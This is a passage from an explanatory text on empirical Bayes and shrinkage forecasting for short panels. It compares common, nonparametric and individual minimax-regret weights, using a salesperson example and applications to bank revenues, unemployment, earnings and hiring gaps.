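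Heavier tails change this. Suppose the levels still have mean 10 and variance 2 but follow a double-exponential distribution, whose density falls off as e^(−|A_i − 10|). Far from the centre, the slope of log f approaches −1, and the rule moves every unit there by one contract. This is the limited-translation rule again, except that the distribution determines the cap. If the tails are even heavier and fall off as a power of the distance from the centre, the slope goes back toward 0 and the rule barely moves the most extreme units.

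| Own mean | Forecast, normal levels | Forecast, double-exponential levels |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10.67 | 10.50 |
| 13 | 12.00 | 12.03 |
| 17 | 14.67 | 16.00 |

Both distributions have the same variance, so a forecaster who estimates only λ² cannot tell them apart. Ana's forecast is almost the same in both cases, but the forecast for the person at 17 differs by more than one contract.

There are two ways to estimate the posterior mean of a unit's effect. The first estimates the density of the units' own means directly and uses that density and its slope in Tweedie's formula. The second estimates the distribution of the unit effects, usually as a set of points with probabilities, and then computes the posterior mean by Bayes' rule. The second method doesn't need Tweedie's formula and extends more easily to models with several unknown quantities per unit. Both are nonparametric empirical Bayes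 methods because they don't assume a particular shape for the distribution of unit effects.

The weak point is the tails, where the forecaster most needs the slope and has the fewest observations. Liu and colleagues show this in a simulation with 1,000 units, four periods and unit effects from a skewed gamma distribution with variance 1. Each outcome also depends on the previous one, so they subtract that dependence before averaging a unit's outcomes and shrinking the average. They measure regret against an oracle that knows the distribution of unit effects but not the individual effects, and express it as a share of the oracle's remaining uncertainty about those effects.

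| Forecast | Regret, all units | Regret, top 5% by latest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit's own estimate | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| One pooled regression | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Straight-line shrinkage (normal density) | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Curved rule, smoothed (kernel) density | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Curved rule, mixture of normal densities | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Over all units, the straight-line rule is much more accurate than the own estimates and nearly as accurate as the curved rules. Its regret of 0.13 is only 2% of the MSFE. For the top 5%, it is worse than no shrinkage, while the curved rules remain better. But the kernel version was unstable in the far right tail, and Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasting winners and losers remains difficult. With a few dozen units instead of 1,000, the estimated slope in the tails would mostly reflect chance.

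### Bank revenues and workers' earnings

Liu and colleagues also forecast the revenues of US bank holding companies, before provisions for loan losses and as a percentage of assets. They split quarterly data for 2002–2014 into rolling samples of 4 to 10 quarters, each with 613 to 920 banks, to forecast the next quarter. They compare the empirical Bayes forecast with one that uses each bank's own estimates and with a single pooled regression. In the simplest model, banks differ only in their long-run level. Two other models let each bank respond differently to unemployment, or to unemployment and interest rates.

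In most samples, the empirical Bayes forecast was at least as accurate as the better of the other two. The results for the unemployment model with six quarters of data show why that is useful:

| Period | MSFE against own estimates, pooled regression | MSFE against own estimates, empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2007 | +38% | +8% |
| First quarter of 2009 | −39% | −40% |
| First quarter of 2012 | −10% | −24% |

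The pooled regression was a bad choice before the financial crisis and a good one during it, but a forecaster who used empirical Bayes did not need to know which period they were in.

The results for single banks are less uniform. In the first quarter of 2007, the own-estimate forecast was more accurate than the empirical Bayes forecast for 410 of 727 banks. Part of the large gain in 2009 came from some banks whose own-estimate forecasts were very poor. The application doesn't include a straight-line shrinkage rule, so it supports shrinkage in general more than curved rules.

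The same is true of a more ambitious study of earnings. Song, Lee and Ng (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation in Heterogeneous Coefficient Panel Models*, use earnings records between 1968 and 1993 for 938 people in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US household survey. They first remove the effect of observed characteristics from log earnings, which leaves four unknown quantities for each person: a level, a growth rate with work experience, a noise variance, and how much a good or bad year carries over to the next. They estimate the joint distribution of all four as a discrete distribution with up to 500 points, and use it to compute each person's posterior means.

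They held out each person's last year and forecast it from the earlier ones. Leaving out one extreme observation, the variance of the forecast errors was about 20% lower with the empirical Bayes estimates than with each person's own maximum likelihood estimates. With that observation included, the standard deviations are 0.411 for empirical Bayes and 0.456 for maximum likelihood, a 19% reduction in variance. The separate estimates do worse largely because one person's record is too little data to estimate four quantities well. The individual estimates of how strongly one year carries over to the next are widely scattered, and many are negative. The empirical Bayes estimates are mostly positive and lie much closer to their average of 0.42.

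In one of their simulations, with 1,000 units and five periods, the root mean squared forecast error was 0.560 for the separate estimates, 0.490 for empirical Bayes and 0.485 for the oracle. Not knowing the distribution of the unit effects therefore raised the error by only 0.005. However, the simulated noise was normal, as the method assumes.

### Skewed noise mistaken for normal noise

The straight-line rule is the best linear forecast whatever the shape of the noise. The curved rules need the right shape, because they use it to separate luck from lasting differences. Giacomini and colleagues illustrate the danger with one observation Y per unit, unit effects centred on 0, and noise from a gamma distribution with variance 1 and skewness γ. A forecaster who wrongly assumes normal noise and applies Tweedie's formula gets a bias of

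(1 − Y²)/(2/γ + Y).

This bias is the correct posterior mean minus the forecaster's. With γ = 1, it is 0.5 at Y = 0, so the forecast is too low by half a standard deviation of the noise. The bias is 0 at Y = 1 and −1.6 at Y = 3, where the forecast is far too high. Right-skewed noise occasionally produces a very lucky result, and a forecaster who assumes normal noise attributes too much of that result to the unit's level.

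The formula is exact only for a gamma family in which a higher level also changes the spread. For a level plus independent noise it is an approximation, but the error has the same direction. Averaging reduces the bias, because the skewness of an average of T independent observations is γ/√T. For a unit whose mean is three of its standard deviations above the centre, having three observations instead of one lowers the bias from 1.6 of those standard deviations to 1.2. This is still large, so a curved rule that assumes normal noise is poorly suited to short panels with strongly skewed outcomes, such as insurance claims.

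Liu and colleagues tested how much assuming the wrong noise distribution matters on average, again with 1,000 units and four periods. The regret of their mixture rule was 0.05 with normal noise, 0.40 with skewed noise and 1.00 with heavy-tailed noise. The best competing forecast that did not use empirical Bayes had regrets of 0.78, 1.50 and 2.56 in the same three cases. With the wrong assumption, the rule lost most of its closeness to the oracle, but it still clearly beat the units' own estimates and the pooled regression, and it also beat them for the top 5% of units. The objection is therefore less serious for a whole panel than the formula suggests for an outlier.

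### Shrinking toward a smaller group

The rules so far pull everyone toward the same μ. If the staff includes different kinds of people, a closer target can improve both average accuracy and accuracy for an unusual person.

Suppose half the salespeople are experienced and have an average level of 11, and the other half are new and have an average level of 9. Within each half the levels have variance 1, so the variance over the whole staff is still 2. Shrinking toward the mean of each half replaces λ² = 2 with 1 in the formula for W. The weight on a salesperson's own average falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the excess error falls from 0.67 to 0.50. Ana's forecast is 12 if she is experienced and 11 if she is new.

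Smaller groups have less reliable means. With n people in a group, the excess error in this example is 0.5 + 0.5/n, which equals that of the company-wide target when n = 3 and is lower in any larger group. If the grouping is irrelevant, the excess error is 0.67 + 0.33/n, so splitting people into groups of ten adds only 0.03. Both formulas assume known variances. Splitting therefore does little harm unless the groups are tiny.

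The grouping must be based on something other than the outcomes. If the manager puts everyone with an own mean above 10 into a "strong" group, that group's average will be 11.38, but its members' true levels will average only 10.92, because the group's average includes the good luck that shrinkage is supposed to remove. Giacomini and colleagues trace the question of which units are relevant to each other back to the 1970s, and cite a later proposal by Efron to identify them using covariates (observed characteristics).

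### Weighted averages of other units

Some forecasters have no natural groups but suspect that some units resemble each other. Brownlees and Morozov (2024), in *Unit Averaging for Heterogeneous Panels*, let the data pick them. The forecast for unit 1 is a weighted average of the estimates for all units, including its own. The weights cannot be negative and add up to one. Without predictors, their method chooses the weights that minimise

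[Σ w_i(own mean_i − own mean_1)]² + Σ w_i²v_i.

The first term estimates the squared bias from borrowing, and the second is the variance of the average. The forecaster solves this problem separately for each unit, aiming for accuracy on that unit.

In the northern branch, the own means were 12 for Ben, 10 for Carla, 8 for Dev and 6 for Eva, and v̂ was 3. Ben's forecast is 11.4, with a weight of 0.7 on his own mean and 0.3 on Carla's. Dev and Eva get no weight because their means are too far from his. Carla's forecast is 9.87 and uses all four people. Ben gets more weight than Carla does (0.38 against 0.29) because his high mean offsets those of Dev and Eva.

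The gap between two units' own means includes the noise in both, so the first term is too large on average and the method borrows too little. Brownlees and Morozov accept this bias because subtracting the noise could make the estimated error negative, as can happen with variance estimates in small panels.

The method was tested on monthly unemployment rates in 150 German labour market districts from May 2007 to February 2024. Each district has its own regression of unemployment on last month's unemployment in the district, its region and the country. The regressions were estimated on rolling windows of 40, 60 or 80 months and used to forecast the next month. The table gives the average mean squared forecast error (MSFE) relative to using each district's own regression, so values below 1 are improvements.

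| Forecast | 40 months | 60 months | 80 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free weights on all districts | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Free weights on 15 districts, equal weights on the rest | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Own estimate mixed with the average of all districts | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| Equal weights on all districts | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.33 |

Here, pulling every district toward the overall average made the forecasts worse, but averaging over well-chosen districts cut the error by more than a third in the shortest windows. The gains were largest for districts whose own regressions gave poor forecasts, mainly in the former East Germany. The third row uses a separate weight for each district, so it does not test the common weight. Each weight is computed from the gap between that district's estimate and the average, and a single gap is a very noisy guide to the right weight.

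In Brownlees and Morozov's simulations, rules with many free weights helped most for units far from the average, but typical units gained most from rules with few free weights. These results all concern histories of 30 months or more. They designed the method for moderately long panels, and with three months of sales the differences between people would be largely noise.

*Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage* lies between one common target and a separate average for every unit. Davis and Hector (2026), in *Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models*, give each unit its own weight π_i on a shared target, and let the target depend on those weights. Without predictors, the forecast and the target are

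(1 − π_i) × own mean_i + π_i × target,

target = Σ (π_i/v_i) own mean_i / Σ (π_i/v_i).

The usual rule is the special case π_i = v_i/(λ² + v_i). Then π_i/v_i = 1/(λ² + v_i), and the target is the matching estimate of μ for units with unequal noise. Davis and Hector don't require all the weights to come from one λ², so a unit can borrow less because it differs from the others, even if its own mean is just as noisy as theirs. A unit with π_i = 0 keeps its own mean and drops out of the target. If the northern branch set Ben's weight to 0 and gave the other three equal weights, Ben would stay at 12 and the others would move toward 8 instead of 9.

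Choosing a separate weight for each unit is difficult. Davis and Hector show that, in a common special case, minimising SURE (the estimate of the error that Xie and colleagues use) leads to too much borrowing on average, and often to forecasts worse than the units' own estimates. They use a corrected error estimate instead. They also prove that, for suitable weights, some borrowing always beats none in total squared error, even when the units differ a lot, but the proof does not identify those weights. In a short panel, a unit may look different only by chance, so a rule that stops borrowing for such units gives up shrinkage where their own averages are most likely to mislead.

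## Weights computed from a unit's own history

Giacomini and colleagues compute a unit's weight from its own observations and the pooled mean, the only number they take from the rest of the panel. Ana's weight would depend on her three months of data and the company average of 10. If her colleagues' records became more alike while their average stayed at 10, her forecast would not change.

In their model both variances, λ_i² and σ_i², can differ from unit to unit and be related in any way. The levels and the noise can have heavy tails as long as the variances are finite. The oracle weight for unit i is

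W_i = λ_i²/(λ_i² + σ_i²/T).

*A Robust Method for Microforecasting and Estimation of Random Effects* (2023) presented an early version of the method, which was already intended to use the data to determine how much each individual borrows from the others.

### One true level per unit

Ana has only one true level, and λ_i² describes how far from μ the level of a person like her might have been. If everyone shares one λ², the forecaster can estimate it from the spread of her colleagues' levels. If every unit has its own, her colleagues' levels provide no information about her λ_i², and the forecaster has to guess a variance from a single draw that he observes only with noise.

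The average of (Y_it − μ)² over a unit's history has expected value λ_i² + σ_i², so subtracting an estimate of σ_i² gives an unbiased estimate of λ_i². But as the history gets longer, this estimate converges to (A_i − μ)², the squared deviation of the unit's one drawn level from μ, not to λ_i². If the levels are normal, this squared deviation is less than a tenth of λ_i² for one unit in four and more than 2.7 times λ_i² for one unit in ten.

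The difficulty looks different if Ana's level is a fixed number. The weight that minimises w²v_i + (1 − w)²(A_i − μ)² is

(A_i − μ)²/[(A_i − μ)² + v_i],

and now the squared distance is exactly what the forecaster needs. In a short panel, though, he knows that distance only through Ana's own mean, which contains the very noise that shrinkage should remove.

This is the problem of estimating the mean of a normal distribution from one observation. *Bayesian Estimation of the Normal Location Model* (2025) calls it possibly the simplest estimation problem, but it has no uniformly best solution. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, note that the unbiased estimate is admissible, meaning that no other estimator has a lower mean squared error for every possible true mean. The James–Stein rule can have a lower error than the units' own means whatever the true levels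 are, but only because the error is summed over at least four units. With one unit, any rule that has a lower error than the own mean for levels near μ must have a higher error at some other level.

A unit's own mean may still be a poor estimate. Magnus (2002), in *Estimation of the mean of a univariate normal distribution with known variance*, argues that the observation is not necessarily a suitable estimate of the mean, and compares alternatives by their risk and regret. Hansen (2015), in *Shrinkage Efficiency Bounds*, extends this work to several means under total squared error and constructs a shrinkage rule with a much lower maximum regret than earlier ones.

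### Three feasible weights

Giacomini and colleagues propose three ways to compute a weight from one unit's data. G_i denotes the gap between the unit's own mean and μ, and v̂_i = σ̂_i²/T is the estimated noise in that mean.

**The estimated oracle weight** replaces λ_i² and σ_i² in the formula for W_i with estimates:

[Σ(Y_it − μ)²/T − σ̂_i²] / [Σ(Y_it − μ)²/T − (T − 1)σ̂_i²/T],

with 0 in place of a negative numerator. The numerator estimates λ_i² and the denominator estimates λ_i² + σ_i²/T. Giacomini and colleagues compute σ̂_i² from the differences between neighbouring periods. With the usual within-unit variance the formula becomes much simpler, because the average squared deviation from μ is then exactly G_i² + (T − 1)σ̂_i²/T. The numerator becomes G_i² − v̂_i, the denominator becomes G_i², and the weight is

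max(0, 1 − v̂_i/G_i²).

This looks like the James–Stein formula for a panel with a single unit. It estimates the between-unit variance from only one squared gap.

**The minimax-regret weight** is

1 − 1/√(ζ² + 1), with ζ² = (largest of the unit's squared deviations from μ)/v̂_i.

**The inverse-error weight** compares how well the own mean and μ fit the unit's past. Let S_own be the sum of squared deviations from the own mean and S_μ the sum of squared deviations from μ. The weight is

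(1/S_own)/(1/S_own + 1/S_μ).

Since S_μ = S_own + T × G_i², the own mean always fits at least as well as μ, so this weight is never below 1/2. An out-of-sample version compares the two forecasts' errors in the latest period or periods. It can fall below 1/2, but with a short history it may depend on a single forecast error.

For example, let T = 2 and μ = 0. A unit with data (1, 3) has an own mean of 2 and a within-unit variance of 2, so v̂ = 1. A unit with data (0, 2) has the same v̂ but an own mean of 1. With two periods, all three weights depend only on |G|/√v̂, the gap measured in estimated standard errors.

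| Gap in standard errors | Data | Estimated oracle | Minimax regret | Inverse error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 4 | (3, 5) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The estimated oracle weight jumps from 0 to 0.75 between the second and third rows, although each observation moves by only half of the difference between the two periods. The other two weights change more gradually.

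Ana's record over three months is 12, 15 and 12, and μ = 10. With the usual within-unit variance, her weight is 0.89 by the estimated oracle, 0.80 by minimax regret and 0.85 by inverse error. These weights give forecasts of 12.7, 12.4 and 12.5, all above the 12 from the common weight. In the northern branch, Ben is 3 contracts above the pooled mean, and the same three methods give him weights of 0.67, 0.72 and 0.71. Carla is 1 contract above it and gets 0, 0.60 and 0.54. The moment recipe gave both of them 0.55.

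If σ̂_i² is estimated from differences between neighbouring months, the weight also depends on the order of the months. Ana's minimax-regret weight is then 0.76, but would have been 0.83 if her best month had come last.

### How much each weight can shrink

The largest squared deviation from μ is at least G_i², so ζ² is at least G_i²/v̂_i. The minimax-regret rule moves the own mean by |G_i|/√(ζ² + 1), which is therefore always less than one estimated standard error, √v̂_i. This limit is similar to the cap in Efron and Morris's limited-translation rule. For a unit very far from μ, the move is almost exactly one standard error. With normal noise, the excess error then approaches 2v, half of it from noise and half from the move.

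The largest squared deviation also can't be smaller than the average one, which is at least (T − 1)v̂_i. So ζ² is at least T − 1, and the minimax-regret weight is never below

1 − 1/√T.

The smallest possible weight is 0.29 with two periods, 0.42 with three and 0.71 with twelve. Suppose the salespeople differ very little, with λ² = 0.2 and v = 1 after three months. The best common weight is then 1/6, but every salesperson gets a weight of at least 0.42. Even a fixed weight of 0.42 for everyone would have an excess error of about 0.245, compared with 0.167 for the best common weight.

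The inverse-error weight gives the own mean too little weight when the history is long. For a salesperson whose level is 12, with μ = 10 and σ² = 3, the weight tends to 7/10 as the months accumulate. The forecast therefore tends to 11.4, even though the own mean would by then be almost exactly 12. This happens because both sums of squares contain the ordinary monthly noise, which neither forecast can predict and which makes the two forecasts look closer in accuracy than they are. The formula also ignores the correlation between their errors, as did the simple rule for combining forecasts that gave Ana's own mean a weight of 5/9. Giacomini and colleagues intend the inverse-error weight for very short histories, and recommend it as an option when the model is in doubt, because it does not rely on the model's assumptions.

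### Why subtracting the noise goes wrong for one unit

A forecaster should subtract v̂ from the variance of the own means for a whole panel, but the same subtraction for a single unit makes the weight very unstable. With two periods, normal data and λ² = σ², the right weight is 2/3, but the estimated oracle weight is 0 for one unit in three.

de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Empirical MSE Minimization to Estimate a Scalar Parameter*, study a weight without the subtraction. They combine an estimator that is always reliable with one that is more precise but may be biased, and choose the weight that minimises the estimated mean squared error. If μ is known and takes the place of the precise estimator, the weight on the own mean is

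G_i²/(G_i² + v̂_i),

which is 0.80 for the data (1, 3) and 0.50 for (0, 2).

They prove that this rule is not always better than the reliable estimator, but that its largest possible gain exceeds its largest possible loss. They then consider a family of rules that subtract a multiple of the estimated noise variance v̂_i from the squared gap and use 0 if the result is negative. Subtracting v̂_i itself gives the estimated oracle weight. For every rule in the family, the largest possible loss relative to the original rule exceeds the largest possible gain.

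Their results hold in large samples, where the noise variance is known almost exactly. A panel with two or three periods gives a less precise estimate of that variance, so the results explain only part of the poor performance of the estimated oracle weight.

### Where the minimax-regret formula comes from

A minimax-regret rule minimises the largest possible regret, which is the error beyond that of the best rule. Giacomini and colleagues follow the economist Charles Manski, who advocates this criterion for decisions under a lot of uncertainty. Minimising the largest possible MSFE instead would be of little use, because it would just select the own mean or the pooled mean, depending on which variance could be larger.

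Write x for the unit's true distance from μ and u for the averaged noise in its own mean, so that G = x + u. A forecast with weight w misses the true level by w × u − (1 − w) × x. Given the unit's data, the excess error is

w² E[u²] + (1 − w)² E[x²] − 2w(1 − w)δ, with δ = E[xu],

where every expectation is conditional on the data. Giacomini and colleagues set δ to zero in their formula. Dividing what is left by E[u²] gives w² + (1 − w)²ζ², where ζ² = E[x²]/E[u²] is the unit's signal relative to its noise. If we knew ζ², the best weight would be ζ²/(ζ² + 1), and the smallest possible value would also be ζ²/(ζ² + 1). The regret of a weight w, in units of E[u²], is therefore

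w² + (1 − w)²ζ² − ζ²/(ζ² + 1).

Suppose the forecaster knows only that ζ² lies between 0 and some bound B. The proof then has three steps.

1. The regret is convex in ζ². The middle term is a straight line in ζ², and −ζ²/(ζ² + 1) equals 1/(ζ² + 1) − 1, which is convex. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so only ζ² = 0 and ζ² = B matter.

2. At ζ² = 0 the regret is w². At ζ² = B it is w² + B(1 − w)² − B/(B + 1). The two are equal when (1 − w)² = 1/(B + 1), which gives w = 1 − 1/√(B + 1).

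3. This weight has the smallest maximum regret. A larger w raises the regret at ζ² = 0. A smaller w raises the regret at ζ² = B, because that expression falls in w until w reaches B/(B + 1), which is larger than the proposed weight.

For the data (1, 3), B is 9 and the weight is 0.68. The regret is 0.47 at both ends of the range of ζ². By comparison, the own mean would have a regret of 1 if the unit's level were equal to μ, and equal weights would have a regret of 1.6 at ζ² = 9. A forecaster who was sure that ζ² = 9 would use a weight of 0.9. The lower weight protects against the possibility that the unit's level is near μ and its record was luck.

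Armstrong and colleagues measure regret as the ratio, not the difference, between an estimator's error and that of an oracle that knows how large the bias of the more precise estimator could be. In one of their examples, the effect of an additional newspaper on voter turnout, a precise but possibly biased estimate is 0.26 percentage points (standard error 0.09) and an unbiased one is 0.43 (standard error 0.14). Their near-optimal rule moves the unbiased estimate toward the precise one by at most 0.64 standard errors of the difference, which gives about 0.36. The rule's mean squared error is never more than 46% above the oracle's. Compared with the unbiased estimate's, it is about 40% lower if there is no bias and 29% to 39% higher if the bias is large. The usual practice of testing for bias and then choosing one of the two estimates can have a mean squared error 118% above the oracle's.

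The ratio suits their example because even the precise estimate has some noise. In a large panel the pooled mean has almost no noise, so the oracle's excess error for a unit at exactly μ is nearly zero, and dividing by it would give an enormous ratio. Subtracting the oracle's excess error instead avoids this problem.

### What the proof assumes

The dropped term δ is the expected value of xu given the data, where x is the unit's true distance from μ and u is the noise in its own mean. The noise is independent of the unit's level, so xu averages zero over all possible data, but its expected value given the observed data is generally not zero. Ana's own mean is 3 above μ, so x + u = 3, and a larger x means a smaller u. With normal levels and λ² = 2, x has a posterior mean of 2 and a posterior variance of 2/3. That gives E[x²] = 4.67, E[u²] = 1.67 and δ = 1.33. The best weight is 2/3, and leaving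 out δ gives 0.74 instead.

For a salesperson whose own mean is 11, δ is −0.44, and dropping it lowers the weight from 0.67 to 0.59. So even if the variances were known and the levels were normally distributed, the formula without δ would shrink people far from the pooled average too little and people near it too much. Some of the variation in the weights therefore comes from the approximation and isn't evidence about the person. Giacomini and colleagues derive the exact expression with δ, but expect that estimating δ would make the feasible weights worse.

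δ is exactly zero in a simplified setting where the forecaster uses only the latest outcome as the unit's own forecast and computes the weight from the earlier outcomes, so that the forecast and the weight are independent. This simplifies the theory but wastes data in practice, because Ana's own forecast would have a noise variance of 3 instead of 1.

The theorem takes the bound B as given, but a forecaster doesn't know it. The largest squared deviation in the unit's history can be used instead, which Giacomini and colleagues call a heuristic rule. One lucky month raises this estimate, and it tends to grow with T because a longer history is more likely to include an extreme month. The formula is therefore minimax-regret optimal only if the estimated bound is right.

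All three weights use a noise variance, σ̂_i², estimated from the unit's own months. Leo's three months are identical, so his estimated variance is zero and his own average still gets a weight of 1.

### What the optimality theorem covers

A separate theorem (Theorem 3.1 in the 2026 version) compares three forecasts for one unit in the simplified setting: the latest outcome, μ, and a mix of the two with a weight W computed from earlier periods. It states that the mix has the smallest maximum regret of the three over ratios λ_i²/σ_i² between 1 − ν and 1 + ν, with ν below 1.

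The theorem needs W to lie between 0 and 1 and (1 − W)² not to be positively correlated with (A_i − μ)². This excludes only weights that shrink unusual units more than ordinary ones. The excess error of the mix is then at most

σ_i² E[W²] + λ_i² E[(1 − W)²],

which can't exceed the larger of σ_i² and λ_i², because W² + (1 − W)² is at most 1. Its regret is therefore at most |λ_i² − σ_i²|, which is at most νσ_i². The other two forecasts have a regret of at least νσ_i² at opposite ends of the range.

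This requirement is weak, since a fixed weight and the common James–Stein weight also meet it. The theorem shows that mixing is safer than choosing, but not that a weight computed from the unit's own history is better than a common one.

Giacomini and colleagues argue that a weight which responds to the unit's level gives a further improvement, keeping all else equal. Writing m for the average weight, the excess error is

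σ_i²m² + λ_i²(1 − m)² + (σ_i² + λ_i²) Var(W) + Cov[(A_i − μ)², (1 − W)²].

When a weight responds to the level, the covariance is negative, which is the source of the gain. But such a weight also varies from one history to another, which adds the variance term. With normally distributed levels, λ² = σ² = 1, and a weight computed from two earlier periods, the variance term is about 0.10 and the covariance about −0.09, so they nearly cancel.

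Giacomini and colleagues simulated unit effects from four double Pareto distributions, whose tails fall off as a power of the distance from the centre. The covariance went from −0.134 for the lightest tails to −0.254 for the heaviest.

### Maximum regret in simulations

To compare the rules in a case the theorem doesn't cover, Giacomini and colleagues simulated one unit over four periods, with normal noise of variance 1 and a normal unit effect. They used the outcome in period 3 as the unit's own forecast for period 4 and computed the individual minimax-regret weight from periods 1 and 2. Over the range of ratios they considered, the maximum regret was about 1 for the own forecast, 1.4 for the pooled mean and 0.27 for the individual weight.

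The regret of 0.27 occurs when the unit effects do not vary. The best weight is then 0, but the individual weight W averages 0.47, and its regret is the average of W².

An equal split of the two forecasts, which needs no data, has a regret of 0.25 in that case and less at every other ratio up to 3. So over a narrow range of ratios the individual weight is no safer than a fixed one, but it has a clear advantage when the ratio could be much larger. At a ratio of 10, the excess error is 2.75 for the equal split, about 0.95 for the individual weight and 1 for the own forecast. At still larger ratios the individual weight does worse than the own forecast, because it continues to move extreme units by about one standard error. At a ratio of 100 its excess error is about 0.4 higher.

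Another simulation compared the feasible weights, using the mean of two periods to forecast a third. The ratio λ²/σ² took 50 values up to 2, with 10,000 repetitions. The minimax-regret weight had the lowest maximum regret, and the in-sample inverse-error weight was slightly worse at every ratio. The estimated oracle weight and the out-of-sample inverse-error weight did poorly over most of the range.

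If the units are alike, all three weights do worse than a common weight estimated from many units. With two periods, normal noise and no differences between units, the excess error is 0.53v for the minimax-regret weight, 0.55v for the estimated oracle weight and 0.70v for the inverse-error weight. The common weight's excess error would be close to zero.

### Individual weights against James–Stein

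The most direct comparison with the common weight is a simulation by Giacomini and colleagues of 10,000 units, each with two periods and normal noise of variance 1. They drew the unit effects from distributions with increasingly heavy tails. The table shows the MSFE of the minimax-regret weight minus that of James–Stein, so a negative number means individual weights forecast better. The third column is the MSFE of the best common weight.

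| Distribution of unit effects | λ² | MSFE, best common weight | Individual weight minus James–Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1.33 | +0.019 |
| Normal | 3 | 1.43 | +0.025 |
| Double exponential | 2 | 1.40 | −0.005 |
| Double Pareto | about 1.1 | 1.34 | −0.027 |

All four differences are at most 2% of the MSFE and between 1% and 8% of the excess error.

The result for the heaviest-tailed distribution, the double Pareto, is the least certain. That distribution has no finite fourth moment, so the James–Stein squared error has infinite variance, and a few extreme draws can dominate the average even with 10,000 units.

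The average error also hides which units gain from the individual weight. With normal levels and λ² = 3, the individual weight tends to be more accurate for units near the centre, where the common weight of 0.86 shrinks too little. With the double Pareto distribution, its advantage is greatest in the tails. In the double-exponential design, it does better near the centre and in the tails but worse in between. A forecaster who cares more about the top units than about the average could therefore prefer the individual weight even where its average error is slightly higher.

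In all of these designs the units share the same λ² and σ², as James–Stein assumes. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to individual weights, which are meant to handle variances that differ. But even when the variances differ, the possible gain is limited. Suppose v = 1 and half the units have λ_i² = 0.5 while the other half have 3.5. A forecaster who knew each unit's variance would have an average excess error of 0.56, against 0.67 with the best common weight. A weight estimated from two or three observations can capture only part of that gap, and it adds noise.

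### Gender gaps in hiring at 72 firms

Giacomini and colleagues also applied the minimax-regret weight to an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters on discrimination in hiring. The researchers sent fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers in five waves between October 2019 and April 2021. They sampled 125 entry-level vacancies per firm and planned eight applications for each vacancy. The applications went out in pairs, one with a distinctively male name and one with a distinctively female name. The outcome is the firm's contact gap, the share of male applicants it tried to contact within 30 days minus the share of female applicants. The 72 firms that took part in every wave form a panel with N = 72 and T = 5.

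Shrinkage matters in this panel because each wave includes only about 100 applicants of each gender per firm. If a quarter of applicants heard back and the applications were independent, chance alone would give a firm's gender gap in one wave a standard deviation of about six percentage points.

Kline and colleagues had used an empirical Bayes method by Efron, which divides each firm's gap by its standard error, assumes normal noise, and estimates a smooth distribution of the scaled effects across firms. To return to the original scale, the method also assumes that a firm's scaled effect is unrelated to its standard error. With 72 firms, the estimated distribution, and therefore every firm's forecast, can depend on which firms are in the sample. With individual weights, the other firms affect a forecast only through the pooled mean.

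Giacomini and colleagues report that the individual weights forecast better than the empirical Bayes method and were less sensitive to the sample. The two methods also gave different firm estimates and policy conclusions, for example for a counsellor who uses the estimates to guide job applicants. These results come from one panel of 72 firms in five waves, so they don't show how often individual weights would forecast better in other data.

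### Earnings in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics

The other application uses earnings for a balanced sample of 164 people from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the survey Song and colleagues used for their four-parameter model. The outcome is the earnings residual, the part of earnings left after a first regression. For every year from 1972 to 1992, Giacomini and colleagues forecast each person's residual for the following year. They averaged the squared errors over each person's 21 forecasts, then over people.

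Forecasts from each person's own history and James–Stein forecasts both beat the pooled mean on average. The individual weights had the lowest average MSFE of the four methods, though Giacomini and colleagues say only that their method "remains competitive" on average accuracy, which it was not designed to improve.

People's earnings differ a lot over the long run, so the pooled mean did poorly and no shrinkage rule could beat each person's own mean by much.

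The individual weights on the pooled mean are larger for people near the median of earnings than for people at either end. The formula itself produces this pattern, because ζ² is small for anyone whose past outcomes lie close to μ. The pattern is therefore weak support for Giacomini and colleagues' interpretation that people in the middle benefit most from borrowing information from others. The lower MSFE is better evidence of a benefit, though it does not show which people gained.

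They suggest combining individual weights with James–Stein in future work. This could be useful for a sales force of several hundred people, where the panel gives a reliable common weight but a few people clearly differ from the rest.

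## When a unit's mean drifts or depends on predictors

Every rule so far starts from the plain average of a unit's past observations, which is the right summary if the unit's level is constant and its noise is independent from month to month. Sales records could easily break both conditions. A large customer may order for several months in a row, a salesperson may improve or lose interest, and some of the variation may depend on things the manager can see in advance, such as the number of enquiries in a district.

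### Noise that carries over to the next month

Suppose first that Ana's level is constant but her noise is serially correlated, so that a lucky month tends to follow a lucky month. If noise in neighbouring months has correlation ρ and noise k months apart has correlation ρᵏ, the variance of a three-month average around her level is

(σ²/9)(3 + 4ρ + 2ρ²).

With ρ = 0.5, the variance of a three-month average is 0.61σ², almost twice the 0.33σ² it would be with independent noise. Three good months in a row are weaker evidence that a unit's mean is high if one large order explains all three.

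The usual estimates of the noise in the own mean fall when the true noise rises. Neighbouring months now share part of their noise, and the shared part cancels when we subtract one month from the other. Half the average squared difference therefore estimates σ²(1 − ρ) = 0.5σ² instead of σ². Dividing by three gives 0.17σ² as the noise in the own mean, little more than a quarter of the true figure. Using the spread of the months around the own mean gives 0.19σ², which is only slightly closer.

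For the sales force with λ² = 2 and σ² = 3, the true noise variance of a person's own mean is 1.83, and the own means have a total variance of 3.83. A forecaster who estimates the noise from successive differences attributes only 0.5 of this total to noise and gets a weight of 3.33/3.83 = 0.87 on the own mean. The best weight for estimating a person's level is 2/3.83 = 0.52. The mean squared error for the level is 1.42 with a weight of 0.87 and 0.96 with a weight of 0.52. A larger sales force does not help, because the estimated weight converges to 0.87 instead of 0.52.

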